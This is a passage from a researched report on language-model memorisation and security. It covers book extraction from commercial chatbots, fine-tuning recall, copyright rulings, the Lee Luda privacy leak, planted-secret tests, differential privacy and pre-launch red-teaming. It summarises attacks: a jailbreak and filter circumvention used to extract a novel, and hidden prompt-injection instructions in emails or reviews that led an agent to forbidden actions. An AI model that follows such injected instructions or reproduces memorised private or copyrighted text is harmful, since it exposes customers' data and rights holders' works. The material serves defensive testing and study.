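The researchers notified the four providers on September 9, 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report, but the researchers list no acknowledgement from xAI. When the 90 days ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

Two of the models are no longer available from their developers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as retired from its own platforms on February 19, 2026, though some cloud platforms set their own dates. xAI has redirected requests for Grok 3 to Grok 4.3 since May 15, according to its *Migration Guides*. Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September, and a third-party catalogue entry, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, lists December 1 as that model's shutdown date. GPT-4.1 is still available, and OpenAI plans to shut it down on January 14,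 2027.

No published test of this kind appears to cover the companies' current models. The providers may have improved their filters, or the new models may have memorised more. Nobody can repeat the most striking run on Anthropic's own service because the company has retired the model. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the drawbacks of retiring models.

### Text the model never saw

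A 6,000-word match with a novel cannot be a coincidence, but shorter matches can be, and researchers disagree about what they prove. Some have counted matches of a few words as extraction. Others argue that extraction in general is poor evidence of memorisation, because models can complete text that was never in their training data.

Cooper and colleagues, who got a model to produce a remark that a basketball player made after the model was trained, reject both views. They ask for a matched comparison, in which the tester runs the same procedure on texts the model cannot have seen. These texts should resemble the training texts in source, format and length, so that the tester can measure how well the model does by prediction alone.

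The tester first calculates the probability that the model will continue a training passage correctly, then does the same for *N* unseen passages. The comparison gives

*p* = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (*N* + 1)

If none of 5,000 unseen passages scores as high as the tested passage, *p* is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. A tester who counts a passage as memorised only when *p* is 1% or less will misclassify an unseen passage at most 1% of the time, provided the two sets are comparable.

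Cooper and colleagues tried this on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training ended. When asked for the next ten tokens, the model got 7.54% of the training passages exactly right. The false-positive rate, measured on the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been good guessing. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from one supposedly unseen passage that turned out to have been in the training data. The comparison is good support for the 50-token rule that Nasr's team had used.

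The book study included a looser version of this check, using a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models were trained. None of the models could continue it. One novel is a limited comparison, but the study's main results don't depend on it because a block of 100 words is well over twice as long as 50 tokens.

Cooper and colleagues compared older books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with new ones by the same authors. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing the new novel's quotations from "The Raven", which appeared elsewhere in the training data. They used the highest score of any passage in the new book as the threshold for memorisation in the old one. By this measure, the model had memorised 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and practically none of the novel *Killer Instinct*.

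The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Getting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ to appear at least once, with 95% probability, would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries. At a thousand tries a second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text extractably memorised only if it passes the comparison and the model can also produce it within a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries per passage, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that the model would reproduce exactly falls from 68.5% to 12.3%.

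Chatbot customers can obtain only the extractable part. The larger figure matters if a court asks whether the model itself contains a copy of the book.

### Recall after fine-tuning

The length of a match is also central to a dispute about models fine-tuned to expand plot summaries. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. In one experiment they fine-tuned the models only on books by Haruki Murakami, then gave them summaries of passages by 32 other authors and collected 100 answers to each summary. They counted a word of a book as covered if any answer reproduced it in a run of at least five matching words.

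On average, the models reproduced 48.5% of a book this way, and 85–90% of some books. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had averaged 7.4% across all 81 books. Liu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had restored access to text memorised in pre-training.

In September, Cooper (2026) called the measurement behind the headline figures invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper is not neutral, having co-written both the book study and the paper on matched comparisons, but anyone can check the objections. A five-word match is too short to rule out coincidence, especially with 100 answers generated per passage. The summaries also supply names and events in their original order. A capable model could assemble "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" from a summary that mentions both hobbits and the marsh. Liu and colleagues removed phrases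 that appeared word for word in the summary, but this doesn't remove phrases that rearrange its words.

Cooper also points to a test of GPT-4o trained on machine-written stories instead of novels. Its output still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, although the longest exact match was only 18 words. Coverage of around 20% may therefore mean very little.

A version of the study that breaks the matches down by length supports much of this criticism. In the Murakami experiment, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Since average coverage was 48.5%, roughly 3% of a book was in these long runs. But GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, which is more exact wording than any summary could supply. The study therefore shows that fine-tuning can revive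 extensive recall of a few books, but not that it does so for most books.

As a control for coincidence, Liu and colleagues also compared books with answers the models had written about unrelated books, and found an average coverage of 11.1%. This doesn't settle the question of the summaries, because a summary of one book reveals nothing about another. The missing experiment, which Cooper asks for, would apply the whole procedure, including the summaries, to books published after the models were trained.

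Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, brought out about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami. A company can therefore make a model more likely to recite memorised books by training it on text it has the right to use. Nobody in the study tested fine-tuning on customer-service chats, which carries the separate risk that the model memorises customers' records. All three models tended to reproduce the same books, so changing providers may not help.

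The method is too expensive and awkward for ordinary piracy. Cooper estimates that the answers from GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 a book, for a jumble of fragments that only someone with the book could put in order. Writing the summaries also requires the book. OpenAI has restricted new fine-tuning since May 2026 and will end it for the remaining customers on January 6, 2027, though anyone with enough computing power can still fine-tune an open model.

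### What courts have made of it

Cooper published the criticism because people involved in or planning lawsuits had asked about citing the fine-tuning study. In the United States, such evidence bears mainly on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors, including whether the copying harms the market for the original. A model that outputs whole books could replace the originals, which may not be true of a model that only learns from them.

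In June 2025, federal judges in California accepted the fair use defence for training in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, with limits. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books, as Ahmed and colleagues point out. The *Bartz* ruling did not extend to Anthropic's pirated copies, and the parties later settled. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria suggested that large numbers of competing AI-written works could harm authors' sales, but found that the plaintiffs had not proved it.

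The extraction of Harry Potter from Claude is the kind of evidence that was missing, but how strong it is remains uncertain. It took a jailbreak and about $120, and few readers would go to that trouble for a novel they could buy for much less. The Grok run is more awkward for a provider because it took only plain requests and cost $8.16, though it left out about 30% of the book. The Gemini run cost even less but required getting around the filter.

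Providers' safeguards may also affect the outcome. Liu and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, compare the question with the Google Books litigation, in which a court let Google keep scans of whole books partly because it protected them well. The US Copyright Office likewise said in a May 2025 report that effective limits on a model's output would count in the developer's favour. On this reasoning, a new jailbreak could weaken a defence that had once succeeded.

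Germany's music-rights society sued OpenAI over song lyrics in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers could be infringing copies. It held OpenAI responsible for those answers, not the users who had typed simple prompts. OpenAI had appealed by the time Ahmed and colleagues published in January 2026.

The same month as the German ruling, England's High Court reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. It found no infringement in an image generator because, on the evidence, the model did not store the pictures it was trained on. Liu and colleagues think proof of stored copies might have changed the outcome. If they are right, a provider could infringe copyright in a country where it offers a model even if it trained the model lawfully elsewhere. Appeals and newer cases may change these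 positions.

### When a shop's bot prints protected text

These lawsuits targeted companies that had trained models. A shop that rents a model made none of the training copies and doesn't hold the weights, but its chatbot shows the text to the public. The court in Hamm held Aesthetify responsible for its bot's statements even though an outside firm had built the bot, and a copyright owner could make a similar argument. The shop might be responsible even if a customer tricked the chatbot into showing the text, as with false statements about a third party. A company that runs an open model on its own servers does hold the weights, so if a court decides that they contain a copy of a book, the company possesses that copy.

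A furniture shop's chatbot is unlikely to print a whole novel. The Claude run required 480 "continue" requests, and a limit on conversation length would have cut it short. But song lyrics or a poem fit into a single answer, so the shop also needs an output filter, or at least a chatbot that only discusses furniture. Gemini's own filter sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice naming the book it had recognised. A deployer that relies on such a filter should confirm that it is switched on and that the chatbot can handle an empty answer.

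The shop may also be able to pass some of the cost to its provider through an indemnity, a contractual promise to pay if a third party sues. Microsoft made such a promise to commercial customers of its Copilot assistants in September 2023, provided they had used the product's built-in filters. Terms differ between providers and change over time, so the shop needs to check in its own contract whether the promise covers the model's answers as well as its training, whether there is a cap, and whether it still applies if the shop bought access through a cloud platform.

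A provider may refuse to cover a model that the customer has altered, and the fine-tuning study suggests that fine-tuning can restore recall. If the contract also excludes answers obtained by getting around safeguards, it would not cover a repeat of the Claude run. It might still cover a repeat of the Grok run, in which the model recited Harry Potter on request, without a jailbreak.

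## Private messages repeated by the Lee Luda chatbot, 2021

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, built the chatbot Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) from private messages that people had written to their partners and friends. It collected the messages through its app Science of Love, which gave dating advice to users who submitted their conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service. The company launched Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Less than three weeks later, it announced that it was suspending the bot, after complaints about hateful remarks and about replies containing names, addresses and bank account numbers.

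### How Luda chose its replies

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that Scatter Lab had used the messages in two ways. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users. It also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a response database. When someone wrote to Luda, the software replied with one of these stored messages.

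Luda picked its replies from messages that real women had sent to people they knew, rather than composing them. Most such messages reveal nothing, because thousands of people have written sentences like "I'm still working". But if a woman had once sent a friend her address, Luda could easily have picked that message as a fitting reply when a stranger asked where it lived.

This was training-data leakage in the broad sense but not memorisation in the strict sense, because the words came from a database and not from the model's weights. Kang reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that Scatter Lab had picked the 100 million messages from the roughly 10 billion it had collected. An engineer could have searched that database for phone numbers and deleted the entries containing them.

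According to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, Scatter Lab argued that the model itself posed "absolutely no risk". The company said the model had learned only patterns of conversation and stored data as vectors, which are lists of numbers. That is a poor reason, since GPT-2 also consists of numbers and researchers recovered people's contact details from it. The conclusion was more reasonable for the chatbot that people actually used, because it could only pick its replies from a list, so the risk came from the messages on that list.

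### What users recognised

By January 10, 2021, users of Science of Love were protesting that their conversations seemed to have leaked. Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* reports that the exposed details included real names, bank account numbers and the names of account holders. According to Kim's *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (2021), the public learned from such replies by the chatbot where the data had come from. Scatter Lab had never hidden the source and had even advertised its 10 billion conversations, but its users had no reason to connect an advertisement about AI with their own messages until a chatbot began to repeat them.

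Scatter Lab announced the suspension on January 11. *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* (Buaeri) quotes the company's denial that any identifying information had leaked. The company said it had removed names, all digits and all English text, which should have eliminated phone numbers and email addresses. That August, its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told Chae (2021, *Lee Lu-da 2.0*) that about 20 screenshots had caused the controversy and that 19 of them were "either manipulated or mosaics".

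The regulator investigated the company itself, so the evidence here doesn't rest on screenshots alone, which were weak evidence for the Chipotle and McDonald's bots. The regulator's findings are hard to reconcile with the company's denial. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, reports that Scatter Lab had neither deleted nor encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training. The company may have cleaned the response database more carefully, but *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), a note by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, says the regulator also objected that messages in that database had not been pseudonymised, meaning that identifying details had not been replaced with stand-ins. It is therefore well established that Luda repeated private messages, but the claim that it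 gave out particular people's bank details rests on press reports of what users said they saw.

Scatter Lab had also published samples of the conversations on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Cho's *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, the company admitted that its automatic filter had missed some real names. The regulator found 22 first names and 34 references to places in 1,431 messages, along with people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. A former boyfriend might recognise a whole exchange, even though a first name alone would not identify anyone in a large city.

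That is about one name in every 65 messages. At the same rate, 100 million messages would contain about 1.5 million names, so a filter that caught most of them could still miss a great many. This is only an illustration, because the published sample may not resemble the response database.

A trial before the launch had not prevented any of this. Some 2,000 people tried Luda over about six months, and the company used their chats to draw up a list of banned words. The public version was used by 820,000 people. If one user in 10,000 received somebody's address, a trial with 2,000 people would have had only an 18% chance of revealing the problem, while the public version would have produced about 82 cases.

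### The fine and the lawsuit

On April 28, 2021, the regulator found eight violations of the privacy law and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Slightly more than half of this, 55.5 million won, was a penalty, and the remaining 47.8 million was an administrative fine. The total came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users.

The privacy policies of Science of Love and a sister app, Text At, said that the company might use data for "new service development", and users accepted this by logging in. In its central finding, on consent, the regulator decided that nobody could have foreseen from those words that a chatbot would send their messages to strangers. As Kim points out, the company also had no consent from the people at the other end of the conversations, who may never have heard of the app.

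Other violations would be easy for an ordinary business to commit. Scatter Lab had kept the data of people who had closed their accounts and processed information about users' sex lives without separate consent. It was also accused of collecting data on more than 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's permission, because its services did not check ages. The regulator's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts had disagreed about the case.

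On January 13, two days after announcing the suspension, Scatter Lab offered to delete personal data only for users who asked. On January 15 it agreed to discard the whole response database and the model once the official investigations ended. About 300 people preparing a group lawsuit feared they could not prove their losses without the data, so they asked a court to preserve it. A company in this position can take the chatbot offline at once, but it should get legal advice before deleting anything.

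On June 12, 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay damages. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training a chatbot was scientific research, which the law exempts from the need for consent. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that the awards ranged from 100,000 won (about $73) to 400,000 won for each affected user, and that Scatter Lab appealed.

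Even the smallest award is about 580 times what the company paid the regulator per user. If all 600,000 users had sued and received that minimum, the company would have owed 60 billion won. The case stayed affordable mainly because few people join such lawsuits.

Luda returned on October 27, 2022, with a model that generates its own sentences. Lee, in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, reports that the new design was meant to stop the bot from repeating sentences written by people. It fixed the fault of 2021, but a leak was still possible because a generative model can memorise and repeat its training text. Scatter Lab's other precaution, pseudonymising the training messages, was probably more valuable, since a model can't leak a name that isn't in its training data.

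### Fine-tuning on customer records

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer chats creates a risk similar to that of the second Luda. These chats contain order numbers, complaints and home addresses that exist nowhere else, and fine-tuning usually involves several passes over them, which makes memorisation more likely.

Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a thesis on memorisation in fine-tuned models, tested Meta's open model Llama 2 on medical texts about the side effects of drugs. The method was LoRA, a cheap and common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights are arranged in large tables called matrices. If *W* is one of these, LoRA replaces it with

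*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner matrices. Their width, called the rank, sets how much the addition can hold. One of the matrices in the version of Llama 2 that Savine describes has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, the addition has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many.

Savine's models memorised text despite the addition's small size. Higher ranks led to more memorisation, though each further increase added less. Memorisation also depended on which matrices the addition changed. In the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, "query" and "key" matrices determine which earlier tokens count, while "value" and "output" matrices determine what information passes on. Training the value and output matrices caused more memorisation. An engineer who adjusts these settings to get better answers therefore also changes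 how much the model memorises, perhaps without knowing it.

Savine gave the model the first half of each text and measured how much of the second half it reproduced. The texts it reproduced best were also those with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity is partly linked to memorisation by definition, because a model that has memorised a text assigns high probability to its tokens. A deployer can still use perplexity to check whether fine-tuning has caused memorisation. If a chat's perplexity falls from 20 in the original model to 2 after fine-tuning, while similar chats left out of the training fall only to 12, the model has probably learned that particular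 chat and not just the shop's writing style.

Savine also cites a stricter definition, called counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation of *x* = performance on *x* when trained with *x* − performance on *x* when trained without *x*

Both terms are averages over many training runs. Any shop's model will finish "Your order has been" with "shipped", whether or not a particular customer's chat was in the training data, so the difference is close to zero. The difference may be large for that customer's phone number. Most companies can't afford to train a big model many times, so the comparison with the original model is useful.

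An attacker who knows how a customer's record begins needs little skill to guess the rest. Al Sahili and colleagues tested a pre-trained model, not a fine-tuned one, and compared elaborate methods for picking the true continuation from 20 candidates. The best methods were only slightly better than choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability. They also cite a finding that the records most vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a record was in the training data, are not necessarily the easiest to extract. A company that tests for one risk may therefore miss the other.

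### The planted-secret test

A deployer can measure memorisation without putting a real customer at risk by adding invented secrets to the training data. Nicholas Carlini, who later led the study of GPT-2, introduced this test with several colleagues in 2019. Suppose a furniture shop adds a fake chat in which a customer writes "my loyalty code is" followed by nine random digits. There are a billion possible codes. After fine-tuning, the shop uses the model to calculate how probable each code is in that sentence and ranks them from most to least likely. The result is the secret's exposure:

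exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

The base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 29.9. If the planted code ranks first, the second term is zero and the exposure is about 30 bits, the highest possible. The exposure is about 20 bits if the code ranks 1,000th, and one bit if it ranks in the middle of the list.

If the model has learned nothing about the code, every rank is equally likely, and the chance of an exposure of at least *b* bits is

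2^−*b*

A score of ten bits or more would then come up about once in 1,000 tests. A score of 20 bits for a single planted code is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, while a score of two bits is very weak evidence.

The shop can compare the planted code with a million random codes instead of ranking all billion. If none of the million is more probable than the planted code, the shop can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than three in a million of all possible codes are more probable. The exposure is then at least log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 3), or about 18 bits.

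It is worth planting several codes, some once and others five or 20 times, because real customers repeat themselves. A person who complains every week may appear in the data 50 times. If the codes planted once score near zero and those planted 20 times score 30 bits, the shop knows it has to remove repeated details before it trains the version it will release.

Even if the planted code is the most likely of a billion possible codes, it might appear in only one answer in a million, so the shop also needs the probability of extraction that Hayes and colleagues calculate. Ranking the codes requires the model's token probabilities, which a company that fine-tunes through a provider's service may not have access to.

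The choice of secret also matters because the formula depends on the number of possible alternatives to it. Savine used a document from the medical data as the planted text. Anyone can list the alternatives to a nine-digit number, but it is much less clear what all the alternatives to a sentence about drug side effects would be.

### Differential privacy

A test can find memorisation, but differential privacy limits it mathematically. The idea is that the result of training should be almost the same whether or not a particular record was in the data. A randomised training method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of data *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in a single record, and any set of results *S*,

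Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Suppose a model trained without a customer's chat has a one-in-a-million chance of answering some question with her phone number. If ε is 1, adding her chat can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million. If ε is 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 in a million. A supplier's statement that it uses differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε.

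The deployer should also define a record as everything from one customer. If the guarantee covers a single chat with ε = 1 and the customer has had ten chats, the limit for all ten is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times the original chance, which is hardly any protection. Even defining records by customer would not have been enough for Science of Love, because each conversation belonged to two people.

The usual method limits how much any one record can change the model's weights at each training step, then adds random noise to the change. Practical versions also allow a tiny probability, written δ, that the privacy guarantee fails.

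The noise added in differential privacy makes a model less capable because it hides what appears in only one record, including useful details such as the single chat in which an employee solved an unusual problem with a sofa bed. More noise gives stronger privacy but worse answers. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights trained with differential privacy from the start, and described it as about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Fine-tuning a finished model with differential privacy should reduce quality less, because the model has already learned the language from other data.

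### Retrieval without an access check

Most customer-service bots don't need to be trained on customer records. They can retrieve a customer's record when a question arrives, which keeps the text out of the model's weights.

A retrieval system can show one customer another's data if it does not check who is asking. The first Luda was in effect a retrieval system without such a check. It searched 100 million private messages for a good match and sent it to whoever was chatting. A shop would repeat the mistake if it built a library of good answers from old customer chats and let its bot copy those answers.

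The software therefore has to check the login before it searches, rather than let the model choose which records to use. A tester can check this with two accounts, as with Eurostar's conversation IDs, by planting a made-up phone number in the first and trying to retrieve it from the second. This takes less work than measuring exposure and gives a clearer result, because the number either reaches the model's input or it doesn't.

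Web search makes the source of a leak harder to identify. If a chatbot gives a stranger someone's phone number, the model may have memorised it or the software may have just found it on a web page. Asking the same question several times with search switched off helps show which happened. If the correct number still appears, the model probably memorised it. If it appears only with search on, retraining the model would not help, and the number's owner should try to have the page removed.

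### When the law treats a model as personal data

European privacy law gives people rights over their personal data, often including the right to have it erased. If a model contains such data, these rights may apply to the model too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and have to judge each case.

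Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the training subjects' personal data directly from the model, and very unlikely that queries could produce such data, whether or not the user was looking for it. Both assessments must take into account all the means that someone might reasonably use. The second condition covers a customer who receives a stranger's address by accident.

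On this view, extraction test results become legal evidence. A company that says its model is anonymous should be able to show which attacks it tried. A 2023 test of ChatGPT that used only ordinary questions would have missed almost everything that Nasr's team later recovered. Scatter Lab's argument that its model stored only vectors would not be enough, because anonymity under the opinion depends on what people can get out of a model, not on how it stores the information.

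Under the opinion, companies that only rent a model containing personal data should also make an appropriate check, before deploying it, that the provider developed it lawfully. If the provider broke the law, regulators can order it to erase the training data or, in serious cases, the model.

The definition of personal data has been changing since then. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data may be personal for a company that can identify the people in it but not for a recipient that can't. Two months later the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the privacy regulation and confirming that companies may rely on their legitimate interests to develop and run AI. The change in definition would be little help to a shop that has fine-tuned a model on its own customers' chats, because the shop can use its customer list to look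 up whose phone number the model has given out.

South Korea has also become stricter since the Luda case. In January 2025, its regulator found that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent the data of 40 million users to Alipay, which used it to build credit-style scores without notice or consent. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* reports fines of 8.3 billion won, about 80 times what Scatter Lab paid, and an order to destroy the model built on the data. That August, in guidelines for generative AI, the regulator listed attacks that extract personal information from training data among the risks companies must address, according to Asia Economy's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development*. The regulator also recommended that companies report any serious weakness to their boards.

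An order to destroy a model is most disruptive when a company has mixed all its data together. If a shop has trained one model on chats from customers who consented and customers who didn't, it can't reliably remove the second group's influence and may have to retrain from scratch. If the model instead retrieved chats from a database, the shop would only have to delete the second group's records.

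## Launching without a security review: what tests find and what the law asks

About 2,000 people tried Luda before its launch, and Scatter Lab still missed the private messages in the chatbot's replies. Many companies probably test less. No major survey seems to have measured how many companies release a chatbot to customers without first trying to break it, so the available figures cover AI and security more broadly.

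### What companies say they check

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) asked whether organisations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them. Of the respondents, 64% said yes, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that check them only once. About a third had no process.

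Respondents could answer yes if their process was only a questionnaire for suppliers and nobody had tested the chatbot by attacking it. "AI tools" also includes software that summarises staff meetings. The respondents included 316 heads of information security, who were in effect assessing their own work. The rise from 37% is too large to be due to sampling chance, but part of it may reflect who answered, since the World Economic Forum had 804 qualified respondents in the latest survey and only 321 in the previous one. The consulting firm Accenture, which sells security services, helped write the report.

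IBM's yearly study of data breaches gives lower figures. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), 38% of the 602 organisations studied had a strict approval process for AI deployments, down from 45%, and 25% used red-teaming, up from 22%. All of them had suffered a breach, so they don't represent companies in general. The researchers think their method favoured organisations with more mature security programmes.

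IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss from "model inversion", in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's outputs, at $6.07 million. That average must come from a small number of cases. About 21% of the report's 602 organisations, or 126, had an incident involving an AI model or application. The most common types each made up 27% of these incidents, which is about 34 organisations if each reported one type, and model inversion was less common. IBM also sells products that the findings favour.

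The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers a representative sample of British organisations and does not come from a vendor. It found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of those had security practices for managing its risks. Businesses that were only considering AI had less reason to have such practices, so the share among those with a live chatbot may be higher. The survey also found that only 15% of businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers, which is worrying for any business that rents its model from one.

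The British cost figures are much lower than IBM's. The median cost that businesses reported for their most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and 95% reported £4,000 or less, whereas IBM's average breach cost $4.99 million. The British survey counts every phishing email that a business identified as an attack, while IBM studies breaches serious enough to investigate. IBM's average is therefore a poor guide to how much a small shop should spend on testing.

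### What outsiders find

Immersive Labs, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a public contest from June to September 2023. More than 34,500 people tried to get a secret out of a chatbot built on ChatGPT 3.5, whose protections grew stronger over ten levels. SecurityWeek's *Beware* reports that 88% succeeded when the bot's only protection was an instruction to keep the secret. The success rate was 71% at the fourth level, which added software meant to stop confidential text from leaking, and 17% at the tenth.

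These percentages are shares of people, who could keep trying, so they don't measure the chance that a single message works. The model is also long out of date. The result still supports the advice to keep secrets out of a system prompt, because one successful user can publish them.

*Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, a study by Palo Alto Networks' security research arm, Unit 42, tested real products instead. Researchers attacked 17 popular AI services by hand through their public websites. The results were current in November 2024. For each goal, the researchers made 2,550 attempts with single messages and 850 with longer conversations. They tested rule-breaking and leakage separately.

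| Goal of the attack | Success with single messages | Success with conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking safety rules (five kinds of harm) | 20.7–28.3% | 39.5–54.6% |
| Revealing the system prompt | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Leaking training data | 0.4% | 0% |
| Leaking personal data | 0% | 0% |

All 17 products broke their rules in at least some tests. Conversations look more dangerous than single messages partly because the researchers used the two strongest conversational methods they knew but six single-message methods, some of them outdated. The best single-message method, which hides a request inside a story, worked 52–74% of the time, more often than the conversational methods overall.

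The products differed even more in how often they leaked training data. The overall success rate of 0.4% represents about ten successes in 2,550 attempts, all from one product and one method, a version of the odd input that had worked on ChatGPT in 2023. The researchers tried that method 25 times on each product. It worked in about 40% of the attempts on the vulnerable product and in none on the other sixteen. A company that had bought the vulnerable product would have learned very little about its risk from the average.

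Unit 42's test can't support its conclusion that current models have robust protections against data leakage. Unit 42 identified the leak by following a link in the output to the web page the text came from. Memorised text without such a clue could easily have passed for an ordinary answer. Less than a year later, Ahmed and colleagues used a different method to extract nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from a production model. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells AI security assessments, but that would give it a reason to exaggerate the risk of leakage rather than play it down.

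*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a larger public competition to attack models that could take actions as well as answer questions. Over a month in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models for $171,800 in prizes. The models worked as assistants in 44 invented settings, with simulated tools and written rules. In one setting, a participant got a medical assistant to open another patient's records.

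Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, with repeated successes against every model. Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in material the model read, such as an email or a web page. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% for chat attacks and 36.8% for hidden instructions. A shop bot that reads product reviews or customers' attachments therefore needs different tests from one that reads only the chat and the shop's own help pages.

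Overall, attacks in the competition succeeded in 12.7% of sessions but only 3.4% of attempts (62,000 of 1.8 million). A follow-up, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), reports 8,648 successes by 464 participants against 13 newer models. That is 3.2% of their 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts they chose to submit for judging, so a supplier could accurately quote 3% and a critic 13% from the same test.

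The first competition's researchers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, including some that had not taken part. Most models broke nearly all of their rules within 10 to 100 tries. An average prankster would do worse, because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, but pranksters can copy attacks too. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to break. Models from the same provider tended to share weaknesses, so an attack that breaks one model may also break a backup from the same family.

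### A review before launch

Suppose a furniture shop plans a bot that answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. The review can start with a list of everything the bot can read or change. Britain's NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to the model's tools. If the bot's access key opens every customer's order, that attacker could get the whole order database, however good the system prompt is. Before any testing, the shop can reduce that risk by giving the bot a key that opens only the logged-in customer's orders.

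The list should also include every source of text that strangers can write, such as reviews and emails. OWASP's lists of risks for language-model applications help the shop find what it has forgotten. The 2025 edition, for example, covers bots with more power than they need, software that uses a model's output without checking it, and users who drive up costs.

Next, the shop decides what must never happen and writes it as rules that someone can test. "The bot never refunds more than $50 without an employee's approval" is testable, while "The bot must be safe" is too vague. Ordinary code should enforce rules like the refund limit, as the NCSC also advises. The shop can use the prompt and a filter for rules about tone or staying on topic, provided it accepts that these will sometimes fail.

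The shop then tests for both risks on the finished product, with its real prompt, filters and tools. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI warns that tests made before deployment may not match actual use, and a provider's published score has this weakness. For jailbreaks, testers should send each forbidden request both in plain words and with jailbreak techniques, repeat it several times, and try long conversations. They should also plant hostile instructions in a review or an attachment.

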